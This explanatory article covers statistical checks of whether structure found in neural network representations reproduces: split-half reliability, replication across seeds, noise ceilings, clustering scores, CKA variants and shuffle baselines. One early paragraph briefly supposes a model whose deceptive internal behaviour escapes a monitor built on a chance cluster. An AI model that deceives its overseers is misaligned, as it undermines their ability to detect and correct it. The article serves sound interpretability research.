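# Testing whether clusters and kernel structure in neural networks are reproducible: split-half checks, replication across seeds and noise ceilings

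## What is being checked, and the three checks

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into lists of numbers, one list per layer. Researchers often search those numbers for structure without using labels. They may sort inputs into groups, look for blocks of similar items, or break the numbers down into a dictionary of recurring parts. *Probing clustering in neural network representations* (Nguyen and Kornblith, 2023) describes a useful result from such a search. Medical researchers grouped a network's internal responses to chest X-rays and found, among the images labeled as collapsed lung, a large group showing a chest drain. Doctors insert a drain to treat a collapsed lung, so a network that merely detects drains has no diagnostic value, and the labels alone would not have exposed this problem.

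The same kind of search can also find groups that disappear when it is repeated on other images or on a second network trained the same way. Researchers can test for this by comparing two halves of the data within one network, comparing networks from separate training runs, and calculating how much agreement imperfect measurement would allow.

### Six words in a layer of four units

The *representation* of an input is the vector of activations that a layer produces for it, with one number per unit (artificial neuron). The table gives invented representations of six words in a layer with four units. The columns on the right show the similarity of each word to all six, measured as the cosine of the angle between two representations. The cosine is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

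| Word | Activations | cat | dog | horse | hammer | saw | drill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 3, 2, 0, 1 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| dog | 3, 3, 0, 0 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| horse | 2, 3, 1, 0 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| hammer | 0, 1, 3, 2 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| saw | 0, 0, 3, 3 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
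| drill | 1, 0, 2, 3 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The 6-by-6 block is the *kernel*, the matrix of similarities between the representations of every pair of inputs. Its advantage is that it does not depend on which unit is which. A second network with 400 units in an unrelated order would still have a 6-by-6 kernel for these words. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) drew on neuroscience to compare trained networks in this way in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. To do so, they introduced centered kernel alignment (CKA), which scores how similar two kernels are from 0 to 1.

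Neuroscientists usually work with distances instead of similarities, which they put in a *representational dissimilarity matrix* (RDM). Subtracting each entry of the table from 1 gives an RDM, with 0.06 between cat and dog and 0.81 between cat and saw. Schütt, in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, treats the RDM as a summary of a whole population of neurons. Researchers can compare RDMs directly between animals, or between a brain area and a network layer.

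The kernel here has two blocks of high values, one for animals and one for tools. A clustering algorithm turns this pattern into explicit groups. K-means, the most familiar one, starts by placing a chosen number of centers among the representations. It then assigns each item to its nearest center, moves each center to the mean of its items, and repeats these two steps until the assignments stop changing. With two centers, it separates the animals from the tools.

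Another kind of structure comes from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry is an *SAE feature*, with an encoder vector that detects it and a decoder vector that writes it. In the example, one feature might write the direction (1, 1, 0, 0). Three times that direction is exactly the representation of "dog" and is close to those of "cat" and "horse". Unlike k-means, which puts each word in only one cluster, an SAE can have several features active on the same word.

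### Why a grouping needs checking

Suppose a researcher sets k-means to three clusters on the same six words. One cluster holds all the animals or all the tools, and the other two split the remaining words into a pair and a single word. The single word can be "cat", "horse", "hammer" or "drill". These four divisions tie for the best fit, so the random starting positions of the centers determine which one k-means returns.

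Most clustering algorithms produce an output whether or not the data contain clusters, as *The Area Under the ROC Curve as a Measure of Clustering Quality* (2020) notes. The number of clusters the researcher requests can also change the scientific claim. In *Cluster Analysis with Resampling for Validation and Exploration (CARVE)*, Wycik, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran k-means on one set of single-cell measurements with 6, 10, 14 and 18 clusters, and each setting would imply a different number of cell types.

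We can find a classifier's mistakes on labeled photographs by checking the labels, but in real use there is no "ground truth" to compare clusters with, as *ClusBench* (2026) puts it. With six familiar words, a reader can see that they divide sensibly into animals and tools. Nobody can inspect a layer of several thousand units and a million text fragments that way, and people can find a name for almost any group if they look at it long enough.

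Reproducibility matters more when people draw safety conclusions from a model's internals. A developer might find a group of inputs that resembles deception, build a monitor around it, and conclude that the model is safe when the monitor raises no alerts, even though the group arose by chance in one run. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that false confidence may be the most insidious risk of this line of research.

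### What can vary, and what "noise" means

Five things can change between one search for structure and the next.

- **The inputs sampled.** In a language model the representation of "cat" depends on the sentence around it. A researcher might therefore average over 100 sentences containing the word, and another 100 would give a slightly different kernel.
- **The units sampled.** An analysis may use only some of a layer's units. Raju (2026), in *Geometric Stability*, shows that this is a separate matter from the kernel as a whole: rotating the axes of a representation leaves its full kernel unchanged, yet can alter how well two halves of its units agree.
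- **The analysis seed.** This is the random number used by the method that looks for structure, while the network stays fixed. It sets the starting centers in k-means and the starting weights of an SAE. Some methods have none. Nguyen and Kornblith chose agglomerative clustering, which merges the closest items step by step, partly because it returns the same result every time.
- **The training seed.** This random number fixes the network's initial weights and, in many studies, the order of its training data. Its effect can be large. In 2020 *Individual differences among deep neural network models* reported that image networks differing only in their initial seed had representations about as different as those of networks trained on images with different statistics.
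- **The training data.** Two networks may learn from different collections of text or images.

The researcher's own choices, such as the number of clusters, also affect the result. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied circuits, the sub-networks that researchers hold responsible for a particular behavior. They measured how much a circuit changed when they resampled the input data and, separately, when they altered the method's settings. Both produced very different circuits. The three checks below concern the first kind of instability and keep the method's settings fixed, so a result can pass all three and still depend on the number of clusters.

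The list omits measurement noise, which anyone coming from neuroscience would put at the top. A person who sees the same picture twice in a scanner produces two different recordings. A trained network gives the same activations for the same input each time if it runs without dropout, a training aid that switches off units at random. The one exception is a small variation that Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces to batch size. When a server processes a request together with a different number of others, it adds numbers in a different order and rounds them differently. A researcher who controls the machine can remove the effect by keeping the batch size constant.

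"Noise" in a network study therefore means variation from sampling. Schütt divides the variation in a brain experiment into a part due to the choice of people, a part due to the choice of stimuli, and a remainder that includes measurement noise. In a network study, training runs take the place of people, inputs take the place of stimuli, and measurement noise is close to zero. Perfect agreement between two runs of the same inputs through the same network is thus no evidence for the structure, because the agreement could not have been lower.

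### The three checks

A *split-half check* uses one trained network. The researcher randomly divides the data into two halves, runs the whole analysis on each, and measures how well the results agree. With 100 sentences per word, a different 50 would go into each kernel, and both kernels would describe the same six words. The agreement between them is the *split-half reliability*.

*Replication across training seeds* compares networks trained with different seeds. For each of three training objectives, *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026) trained ten language models that differed only in the seed for their initial weights. It then correlated the RDMs of every pair, for 45 comparisons per layer. This check is difficult to run on existing models because most developers do not release several training runs of the same model. *Toward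 a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) suggests two open families of language models, the Pythia suite and OLMo 2, for researchers who cannot train their own.

The third check corrects an observed agreement for measurement noise. Suppose the kernels of two networks, each built from its own sample of sentences, correlate at 0.60. Small samples add noise to both kernels, so even two networks with identical underlying structure would not reach 1. The *noise ceiling* is the highest agreement that could be observed, given how unreliable the measurements are. If the ceiling is 0.75, the *corrected agreement* is 0.60 divided by 0.75, or 0.80. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) applied such a correction to fourteen language models. For each category of fact, he found the direction in a model's activations that best separates true statements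 from false ones. He then compared the models on how these directions lie relative to one another. After correction for each model's reliability, agreement averaged 0.798 across the 91 pairs of models.

The table shows the usual form of each check.

| Source of variation | Split-half check | Replication across training seeds | Noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs sampled | differ between the halves | same for every network | differ, to show how unreliable each result is |
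| Units sampled | same (some versions split the units instead) | all units of each network | same within each network |
| Analysis seed | same, or averaged over several | same, or averaged over several | same, or averaged over several |
| Training seed | same | differs | same while estimating reliability; may differ in the agreement under correction |
| Training data | same | same, though often in another order | same while estimating reliability; may differ in the agreement under correction |

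Each check can detect only the instability caused by what it varies. *Shared clones make random cell halves look reproducible in pooled screens* (2026) gives an example from biology. The experiments switched off one gene at a time in large pools of cells, and the analysis looked at genes that the cells were not using, where switching them off should have had little effect. Two random halves of the cells for each gene still agreed, with a median score of 0.27, because the halves shared the peculiarities of the same clones, which are families of cells descended from one ancestor. Comparing two groups of cells in which different guide molecules had targeted the same gene reduced the median to 0.002. Halves of a text collection can similarly share documents, authors or templates.

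What counts as reproducible also depends on what is held constant. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) treats any part of a brain response as reproducible if it can be predicted from the attributes fixed within a trial, which can include traits of one individual. A researcher interested only in what most brains share would need a lower ceiling. Similarly, a cluster that appears in both halves of the data may be a stable trait of one network that no other training run would produce.

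### Gates, and the lack of an agreed standard

A *gate* is a pass-or-fail rule that a finding must meet before anyone interprets it. It specifies a score, a threshold and the data to use, and it works only if the researcher writes it down before seeing the result. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) used a strict gate. The researchers sent 100 requests to a language model that ranked items as a judge, waited at least a day, and sent exactly the same requests again. The gate required the full ranking to match in at least 99 percent of cases. The rankings matched in 78 of the 100 cases, so the finding failed.

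There are no agreed thresholds that clusters, kernels or SAE features must pass. Barez and colleagues call the lack of standardized evaluation a persistent problem in their field. They propose a framework, but concede that its thresholds may lack theoretical grounding and will need calibration against data. Wycik and colleagues find that cluster analysis also lacks shared norms for evaluating its methods. Cutoffs elsewhere vary widely. In genetics, *Predicting transcriptional interactions with GrnPFN* (2026) admitted further datasets if the cosine similarity between their halves was above 0.10, while the study of shared clones describes a rule under which a result is reliable only if its corrected correlation is at least 0.5. These cutoffs apply to different scores on different data, so neither can be carried over to a neural network.

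Researchers who test networks borrowed these checks from older fields. Split-half reliability comes from psychometrics, the study of psychological tests. The RDM and its noise ceiling come from neuroscience, and reclustering subsamples comes from cluster analysis.

### Reliability and validity

Psychometrics also distinguishes reliability from validity, and this distinction limits what any of these checks can prove. A result is *reliable* if it comes out again when someone repeats the measurement, and *valid* if it measures what the researcher claims it measures. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) gives the standard relation between them, which is that high reliability is necessary but not sufficient for high validity. Wycik and colleagues say much the same of clusters, and add that very simple groupings are often the most stable while offering little insight.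 Barez and colleagues likewise score stability separately from causal validity, which is whether the parts a researcher has identified produce the behavior.

A result can be reliable but invalid if the measuring procedure contributes the structure. *COMPASS 2.0* (2026) compared several ways of measuring how the items of psychological questionnaires relate. Reliability was 0.95 when a language-embedding model derived the relations from people's speech, but 0.68 in one case and 0.46 in another when they came from people's own answers. The same scoring procedure is applied to each group of people and can impose the same structure on all of them, so the higher figure does not show that the speech-based structure is more valid.

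Vicidomini encountered this problem in language models. He compared pairs of sentences such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", and read each model's activations at the last token (the unit of text a model processes). When the sentences had no period, a single direction captured almost everything that a full linear classifier could find about truth, and this result replicated in model after model. But the last token was then "star" or "planet", so the direction reflected the difference between those two words. When he added a period, both sentences ended in the same token, and the average gap between the scores of the classifier and the single direction grew from 0.016 to 0.094, where a score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Without this change to the sentences, more models or more data would only have confirmed the first result.

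## Choosing what must reproduce and how to score it

A finding such as "this layer separates animals from tools" can reproduce only in part. A second network might also form two groups but put "horse" among the tools. Or it might form the same two groups but arrange the words inside each one differently. Before running any check, the researcher has to decide which part of the finding must reproduce.

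### Seven levels of claim

The table lists seven things that a researcher might expect to repeat, using the six example words.

| What must repeat | Example | How to score it |
|---|---|---|
| Some clustering exists | The words form groups | Same yes-or-no verdict |
| Number of clusters | There are two groups | Same number |
| Arrangement of cluster centers | With three or more groups, which ones lie close together | Correlation of the distances between matched centers |
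| Assignment of each item | "Horse" belongs with "cat" and "dog" | Adjusted Rand index (ARI), adjusted mutual information (AMI) |
| Full kernel | "Horse" is closer to "dog" than to "cat" | RDM correlation, linear CKA, mutual nearest neighbors |
| Subspace | The animal words vary within one particular plane | Principal angles |
| Single feature | One direction is (1, 1, 0, 0) | Cosine similarity |

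Whether a result looks reproducible can depend on whether clusters or kernels are compared. With three clusters, one k-means run on the six words may group all the animals together, pair "hammer" with "saw", and leave "drill" alone. Another may group all the tools together, pair "cat" with "dog", and leave "horse" alone. The ARI, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groupings, is only 0.32 between the two. Yet both runs used the same representations, so any comparison of kernels would show perfect agreement.

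In trained networks, too, one measure can show agreement where another does not. Nguyen and Kornblith found that training runs recovered the true subclasses of images almost equally well, but in most layers the clusters from different runs had a low ARI with one another. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) used 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model to test whether more capable language models have representations more like those of vision models. With linear CKA, the correlation between similarity and capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after they removed the similarity that chance could produce. With mutual nearest neighbors, it stayed near 0.85. They conclude that the models' representations increasingly match in which items are neighbors, but they find little evidence that the geometry as a whole matches.

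A researcher who picks the level after seeing the results can usually find one where the finding passes, so a gate should also specify the level.

### Scores for groupings

Suppose two analyses each divide the same ten items into two clusters of five. A contingency table counts the items that each cluster from the first analysis shares with each cluster from the second.

| | Second analysis, cluster 1 | Second analysis, cluster 2 |
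|---|---|---|
| First analysis, cluster 1 | 4 | 1 |
| First analysis, cluster 2 | 1 | 4 |

Eight of the ten items agree, but the lowest possible score for two groupings of five and five is six, not zero, because we pair their clusters to maximize agreement.

The Rand index compares pairs of items, so it doesn't require matching clusters between the groupings. Ten items make 45 pairs. The two cells with four items contain six pairs each, so 12 pairs are together in both groupings. Each grouping puts 20 pairs together, which leaves 8 pairs together only in the first and 8 only in the second. The remaining 17 are apart in both. The Rand index is the share of pairs that the two groupings treat alike, (12 + 17) / 45 = 0.64.

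The ARI then corrects for chance. Let T be the number of pairs together in both groupings, A and B the numbers together in each one, and M the number of all pairs:

ARI = (T − AB/M) / ((A + B)/2 − AB/M)

AB/M is the expected value of T if the clusters keep their sizes but their members are random. Here it is 20 × 20 / 45 = 8.89, and the ARI is (12 − 8.89) / (20 − 8.89) = 0.28. With so few items, this is weak evidence, since about one in five random pairs of groupings with these cluster sizes would score 0.28 or more.

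The ARI's correction for chance depends on which clusterings count as random. *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity* (2017) gives a general version of the ARI in which the researcher chooses that set. If the set contains every division of ten items into two clusters of any size, the example scores 0.29. If it contains every possible clustering of ten items, the example scores −0.19. Most of those clusterings have more than two clusters, so two random ones will both separate most pairs of items, which raises the expected Rand index to 0.70. The usual ARI fixes the cluster sizes, and a report that uses any other version should name it.

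AMI applies the same correction to mutual information (MI), which measures how much an item's cluster in one grouping reveals about its cluster in the other. Romano, Vinh and colleagues (2015), in *Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures*, use these formulas:

MI = Σ (n_ij / N) ln(N n_ij / (a_i b_j))

AMI = (MI − expected MI) / ((H₁ + H₂)/2 − expected MI)

Here n_ij is a cell of the contingency table, a_i and b_j are the cluster sizes, and N is the number of items. H₁ and H₂ are the entropies of the two groupings. A grouping has higher entropy when it has many clusters of similar size. For the ten items, MI is 0.193, its expected value is 0.060 and both entropies are 0.693, so AMI is 0.21.

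Romano and colleagues recommend ARI when the reference grouping has large clusters of equal size, and AMI when its cluster sizes are uneven and some clusters are small. Their advice assumes that the reference grouping is correct. A reproducibility check has no reference grouping, but the cluster sizes can still guide the choice between ARI and AMI.

Both scores require both groupings to contain the same items. If the two halves of the data contain different inputs, a researcher can compare the cluster centers instead. After matching the centers, as described below, they list the distance between every pair of centers in each half and correlate the two lists.

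### Scores for kernels

The simplest way to compare two RDMs is to correlate their entries. An RDM is symmetric and has zeros on its diagonal, so only the entries above the diagonal carry information. Six words give 15 of them:

RDM correlation = corr(upper triangle of D₁, upper triangle of D₂)

Researchers often use Spearman's correlation, which compares only the order of the distances. The 15 distances are not independent, because each word contributes to five of them.

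Linear CKA starts from the activations. Let X and Y hold the representations of the same inputs in two networks, with one row per input and one column per unit, after subtracting each column's mean. Then

linear CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. The score is high when pairs of inputs with a large inner product in one network also have a large one in the other.

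Two layers can differ substantially and still have a high linear CKA. For example, a layer with a single unit whose activation is 1 for every animal and −1 for every tool contains no information about differences within either group. Its linear CKA with the four-unit layer is still 0.95, because the split between animals and tools accounts for most of the variation in that layer. Kornblith and colleagues show that linear CKA weights each principal component, a direction of variation in the activations, by how much of the variance it explains.

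In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) deleted principal components, smallest first, from the last layer of BERT, a 2018 language model. They stopped when the change in CKA exceeded the usual difference between two training seeds. They had to delete 97 percent of the components to reach that point, which reduced the accuracy of a simple classifier using the layer from 80 to 63 percent, where guessing gives 50. With the orthogonal Procrustes distance, which rotates one representation to match the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference, they had to delete about 85 percent.

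Mutual nearest neighbors is a more local score. For each input i, the researcher finds the k closest other inputs in each network, N₁(i) and N₂(i), and averages the share they have in common over all n inputs:

mutual nearest neighbors = (1/n) Σ |N₁(i) ∩ N₂(i)| / k

With k = 2, the one-unit network and the four-unit layer score a perfect 1, because each word's two nearest neighbors are the other members of its group. To test the arrangement inside a group, k must be smaller than the number of other members in the group. A related score, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of shared neighbors by the number of distinct neighbors found in either network. If two lists of ten have five members in common, mutual nearest neighbors gives 0.50 and Jaccard similarity gives 0.33, so the two scores need different thresholds.

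### Scores for single features and subspaces

Two features u and v, each a vector in the space of a layer's units, have the cosine similarity

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Two analyses can find the same subspace even when the cosines between their individual features are low. Suppose one SAE has learned the directions (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0), and another has learned (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, −1, 0, 0). No feature of the first has a cosine above 0.71 with any feature of the second, yet both pairs span the same plane. *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) counted networks as converging if individual features were similar or if groups of features spanned similar low-dimensional spaces. The title of a later paper on SAEs, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), describes the situation in the example above.

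Principal angles compare the subspaces directly. The smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other is the first principal angle. The second is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to those already used, and so on. To compute them, a researcher writes each subspace as a matrix whose columns are perpendicular and have length 1, Q₁ and Q₂. The singular values of Q₁ᵀQ₂ are the cosines of the angles. A common summary for two subspaces of dimension p is the mean squared cosine:

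subspace agreement = ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / p

It is 1 for the two pairs of features above.

Two networks have no units in common, so their directions cannot be compared in this way. Kornblith and colleagues instead treat each unit's activations over all n inputs as one vector and compare the subspaces that these vectors span. The cosines of the angles between the subspaces are then the canonical correlations. This comparison is uninformative when a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs. Two unrelated layers of 400 units would normally both span every pattern over the six words, so all the angles between them would be zero. To avoid this, researchers can use more inputs or keep only the largest principal components.

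### Which changes of coordinates a score ignores

If we swap two units of a network together with all their connections, its outputs stay the same, so two training runs have no reason to put the same detector at the same position. A comparison of networks should therefore give the same answer whatever the order of the units. Whether it should also ignore rotation depends on the claim, because rotation mixes the units, which leaves the kernel intact but changes what each unit responds to. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, point out that rotation matters when the axes have a meaning, such as a scale from dark to bright.

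The table shows what happens to each score when such a change affects only one of the two representations.

| Score | Reordering the units | Rotation | Multiplying all activations by one positive number |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARI and AMI, after k-means from the same starting items | same | same | same |
| RDM correlation, Euclidean or cosine distances | same | same | same |
| RDM correlation, distances based on Pearson correlation across units | same | changes | same |
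| Linear CKA | same | same | same |
| Mutual nearest neighbors, Euclidean or cosine distances | same | same | same |
| Principal angles between activation patterns over inputs | same | same | same |
| Cosine similarity of feature vectors | changes | changes | same |

The principal angles between activation patterns also stay the same if each unit is stretched by a different amount. Kornblith and colleagues consider this a defect. Networks trained from different seeds tend to have similar large principal components, and a score unaffected by stretching is the same whether the networks agree in those components or in tiny ones.

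Subtracting each unit's mean is another choice with large effects. The cosine between "cat" and "hammer" is 0.29 with the original activations and −1 after the subtraction, which makes the two vectors exact opposites. Linear CKA includes this step, but a cosine RDM does not unless the researcher adds it.

For SAE features (the last row of the table), cosines between feature vectors are meaningful only when both SAEs were trained on the same layer of the same network. For SAEs from different networks, researchers can run both on the same inputs and correlate their features' activations, as Li and colleagues did for individual units.

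### Matching clusters and features

The number that labels a cluster or feature is arbitrary. If the second analysis of the ten items had swapped the labels of its two clusters, a direct comparison would have found two agreements instead of eight. Relabeling doesn't change the ARI or AMI, but comparing cluster centers or SAE features requires first matching each one to a counterpart in the other analysis.

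The two common ways to choose partners both begin with a table of similarities between every feature of one dictionary and every feature of the other, such as this invented one.

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

*Best-match pairing* takes the highest value in each row. A1 and A2 both match B1, and A3 matches B3, for a mean of 0.75. B2 has no match. The result also depends on which set the matching starts from. Starting from the B features, the highest values in the columns are 0.95, 0.75 and 0.40, for a mean of 0.70.

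*One-to-one pairing* allows each feature only one partner. The Hungarian algorithm finds the complete set of pairs with the highest total. Here it pairs A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3, for a total of 2.05 and a mean of 0.68. It doesn't pair A1 with B1, which have the highest value in the table, because that would leave A2 with 0.50 and reduce the total to 1.85. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physical equations, reports the mean cosine of the matched pairs and the shares above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. In the example, one of the three one-to-one pairs exceeds 0.8, compared with two of the three pairs from best-match pairing from the A side.

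Best-match pairing can never give a lower mean similarity than one-to-one matching, and it can hide cases where one dictionary has several near-copies of a feature and the other has only one. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) found that when best-match pairing gave a feature a closer partner, that partner was already matched to another feature, and that the average gain was slight. Best-match pairing also takes much less compute for large dictionaries and gives each feature a score that does not depend on the others. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* used it for these reasons, then repeated the matching with the Hungarian algorithm. Of the features matched by either method, 97.8 percent were matched by both.

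*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a stricter rule. It matches encoder vectors and decoder vectors separately, then counts how often both matchings give a feature the same partner. This guards against pairing features that write the same direction but detect different inputs. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) uses a looser rule, soft matching, which can divide one feature among several partners while keeping each feature's total weight fixed. This suits cases where one dictionary has a single feature for animals and the other has separate features for cats and dogs, because one-to-one matching could pair the animal feature with only one of them.

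### A circularity in the case for CKA

CKA became popular partly because it did well in a test that Kornblith and colleagues devised. They trained ten image networks with the same design from different random starting weights. For each layer of one network, they searched another network for the most similar layer and checked whether it was at the same depth. It was 99.3 percent of the time with linear CKA, 45.4 percent with linear regression, which predicts one layer's units from the other's, and 1.4 percent with the mean canonical correlation. In Transformers, the design behind modern language models, all the scores did reasonably well.

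Ding and colleagues tested for the same property in five pairs of BERT models trained from different seeds. According to projection-weighted CCA, a variant of canonical correlation, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of the other than from any layer in its own model. CKA correctly placed the two seventh layers closer to each other than to layer 4 or layer 10.

Both tests assume that networks trained from different seeds have similar representations at the same depth. Researchers favored CKA partly because it fits that assumption, so high CKA between seeds is weaker evidence than it seems that the networks learned the same thing.

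The tests check whether a score can tell layers apart, and they put no requirement on its absolute value. A score that gave 0.30 to pairs of layers at the same depth and 0.20 to all other pairs would pass perfectly, while one that gave 0.95 to every pair would fail. In *ReSi*, a benchmark of 24 similarity scores, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) say such relative comparisons are useful because they don't require understanding a score's scale. They add that the comparisons are only as valid as the assumed grouping of the representations.

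This reply removes part of the problem. The tests favored scores that differ less between seeds than between layers, though they did not select CKA for producing high numbers. Some differences between seeds are real. Ding and colleagues also studied 100 copies of BERT that differed only in the seed of their final training stage. On sentences designed so that simple shortcuts fail, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60 percent. The rank correlation between representational distance and difference in accuracy was 0.46 for CKA and 0.57 for projection-weighted CCA, the score that had failed the layer test. In their harder tests, which also varied the seed of the first training stage, no score's correlation exceeded 0.25.

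A CKA of, say, 0.9 between two seeds therefore needs to be compared with something, such as the CKA between different layers of the same networks, especially since CKA can be well above zero for unrelated representations. A second score that is more sensitive to small components, such as the Procrustes distance, would show whether the agreement extends beyond the largest components. No single score is a safe default. Across the six tests in *ReSi*, CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for vision models and eleventh for networks that process graphs.

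## Measuring the agreement that arises without shared learned structure

Ordinary linear CKA can reach 0.80 on unrelated random numbers, and it reached 0.99 in one comparison of two networks whose weights were mostly noise. A researcher therefore needs a *floor*, the agreement to expect without any shared learning, to interpret a score between two trained networks.

Such agreement has several causes. When there are few inputs, kernels can match by chance. The two networks also receive the same inputs, and inputs that resemble each other tend to produce similar activations whatever the weights. The architecture shapes a network's representations too, before any training. (Clusterings need a further baseline, data that contain no clusters, and small samples can also bias the top of the scale by making the noise ceiling look too high.)

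### Shuffling which input goes with which

A researcher can measure chance agreement by randomly reassigning the second network's representations among the inputs while leaving the first network's unchanged. The vector for "saw" might then be assigned to "cat". Both kernels keep all their values, but their rows no longer refer to the same inputs, so any remaining agreement is due to chance.

Chance agreement can be high when there are only six words. The one-unit network that only separates animals from tools scored a perfect 1 against the four-unit layer on mutual nearest neighbors with k = 2. Of the 720 ways to reassign six words, 72 also score 1 because they keep each group of three together, and the other 648 score 0.33. A perfect score therefore arises by chance one time in ten, so it is not significant at the usual 5 percent level.

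Gröger and colleagues turn shuffling into a correction for any similarity score. With 200 shuffles, the minimum they recommend, there are 201 scores including the observed one. The researcher sorts them and takes the 191st as the critical value τ, so that about 5 percent lie above it. For a score s with a maximum of 1,

calibrated score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

Suppose two layers have a CKA of 0.85 and τ is 0.81. The calibrated score is (0.85 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81) = 0.21. Perfect agreement still scores 1, and any score that chance commonly produces becomes 0. The same shuffles also give a p-value, which is the share of the 201 scores (200 shuffled, plus the observed one) that are at least as high as the observed score. It can't be lower than 1/201, or about 0.005. The calculation takes little compute because a shuffle only reorders the rows and columns of an existing kernel.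 For linear CKA, 200 shuffles took 20 milliseconds per pair of layers on one graphics card.

The method assumes that the inputs are interchangeable if the networks are unrelated, which is often false. If 1,000 sentences come from 50 documents, sentences from the same document resemble each other, and the data may be closer to 50 independent observations than to 1,000. Shuffling single sentences would then set the chance baseline too low. Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles for such data. Swapping whole documents gives the chance baseline for 50 observations. Shuffling only within documents leaves document-level agreement in the baseline, so it tests whether the networks also agree on finer distinctions.

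### Why wide layers agree by chance

Let X and Y contain independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, for n inputs and d units each. The numerator of linear CKA, ‖XᵀY‖², adds up d² squared entries. Each entry is a sum of n random products, and its square averages n, so the numerator is about nd². The matrix XᵀX in the denominator also has d² entries, but the d entries on its diagonal compare a unit with itself and are each about n. They contribute dn² to ‖XᵀX‖², and the others contribute about nd². The same holds for Y, and therefore

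chance value of linear CKA ≈ nd² / (dn² + nd²) = d / (n + d)

For 4,096 units and 1,000 inputs, this is 4,096 / 5,096, or 0.80, without any shared learned structure. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an almost identical approximation that also covers layers of different widths.

Gröger and colleagues prove that the chance value for mutual nearest neighbors is k/(n − 1), regardless of how many units the layers have. Each neighbor found in one network has a k in n − 1 chance of being on the other network's list.

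| Inputs | Linear CKA, 768 units | Linear CKA, 4,096 units | Mutual nearest neighbors, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.43 | 0.80 | 0.010 |
| 10,000 | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.001 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.0001 |

Real activations usually have a lower chance value than the table suggests, because a few directions carry most of their variance. What matters is then the effective dimension γ, which Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, measure from the variances λ along the principal components:

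γ = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

With γ in place of d, the formula above gives a chance CKA of about 0.05 on 1,000 inputs for a layer of 4,096 units with an effective dimension of 50. Effective dimension differs between layers and between models, so measuring the chance baseline by shuffling is safer than computing it from the width.

Width also inflates CKA when the networks do share learned structure. Gröger and colleagues prove, for a simple model of two partly related representations, that CKA on a fixed set of inputs approaches 1 as the layers widen, whatever the true agreement. They found the same effect in two families of vision models whose members differed only in width. On 1,024 images, the critical value rose with the combined width of the two models (correlation 0.88). Uncorrected CKA can therefore make large models look more alike than small ones simply because they are wider.

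### Debiased CKA

The inflation comes from the kernel's diagonal, which holds each input's similarity to itself. When a wide layer gives random representations to a few inputs, the vectors are nearly at right angles. The diagonal then dominates the kernel, which makes any two such kernels look alike.

*Debiased CKA* leaves the diagonal out. Let K and L be the two kernels of inner products with their diagonals set to zero, and let kᵢ and lᵢ be the sums of their rows. Then

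h(K, L) = [Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ + (Σkᵢ)(Σlᵢ) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2 Σkᵢlᵢ / (n − 2)] / (n(n − 3))

debiased CKA = h(K, L) / √(h(K, K) h(L, L))

The terms with row sums replace the usual subtraction of means. The score is close to zero on average for unrelated representations and can be slightly negative.

Murphy and colleagues compared two image networks with recordings of human brain activity for the same pictures. When they shuffled the pictures, ordinary CKA fell only slightly for brain scans (fMRI) and not at all for magnetic recordings (MEG). Debiased CKA was zero on the shuffled data. On the correctly paired data, it showed a small agreement for fMRI and none for MEG, so the agreement ordinary CKA measured in the MEG data came entirely from chance. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026), adding random noise to a language model's representations also raised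 ordinary CKA but not debiased CKA.

Gröger and colleagues found that debiased CKA and shuffle-calibrated CKA give nearly the same value for a single pair of layers, where debiased CKA is quicker. Shuffling also works for scores that have no debiasing formula, such as mutual nearest neighbors.

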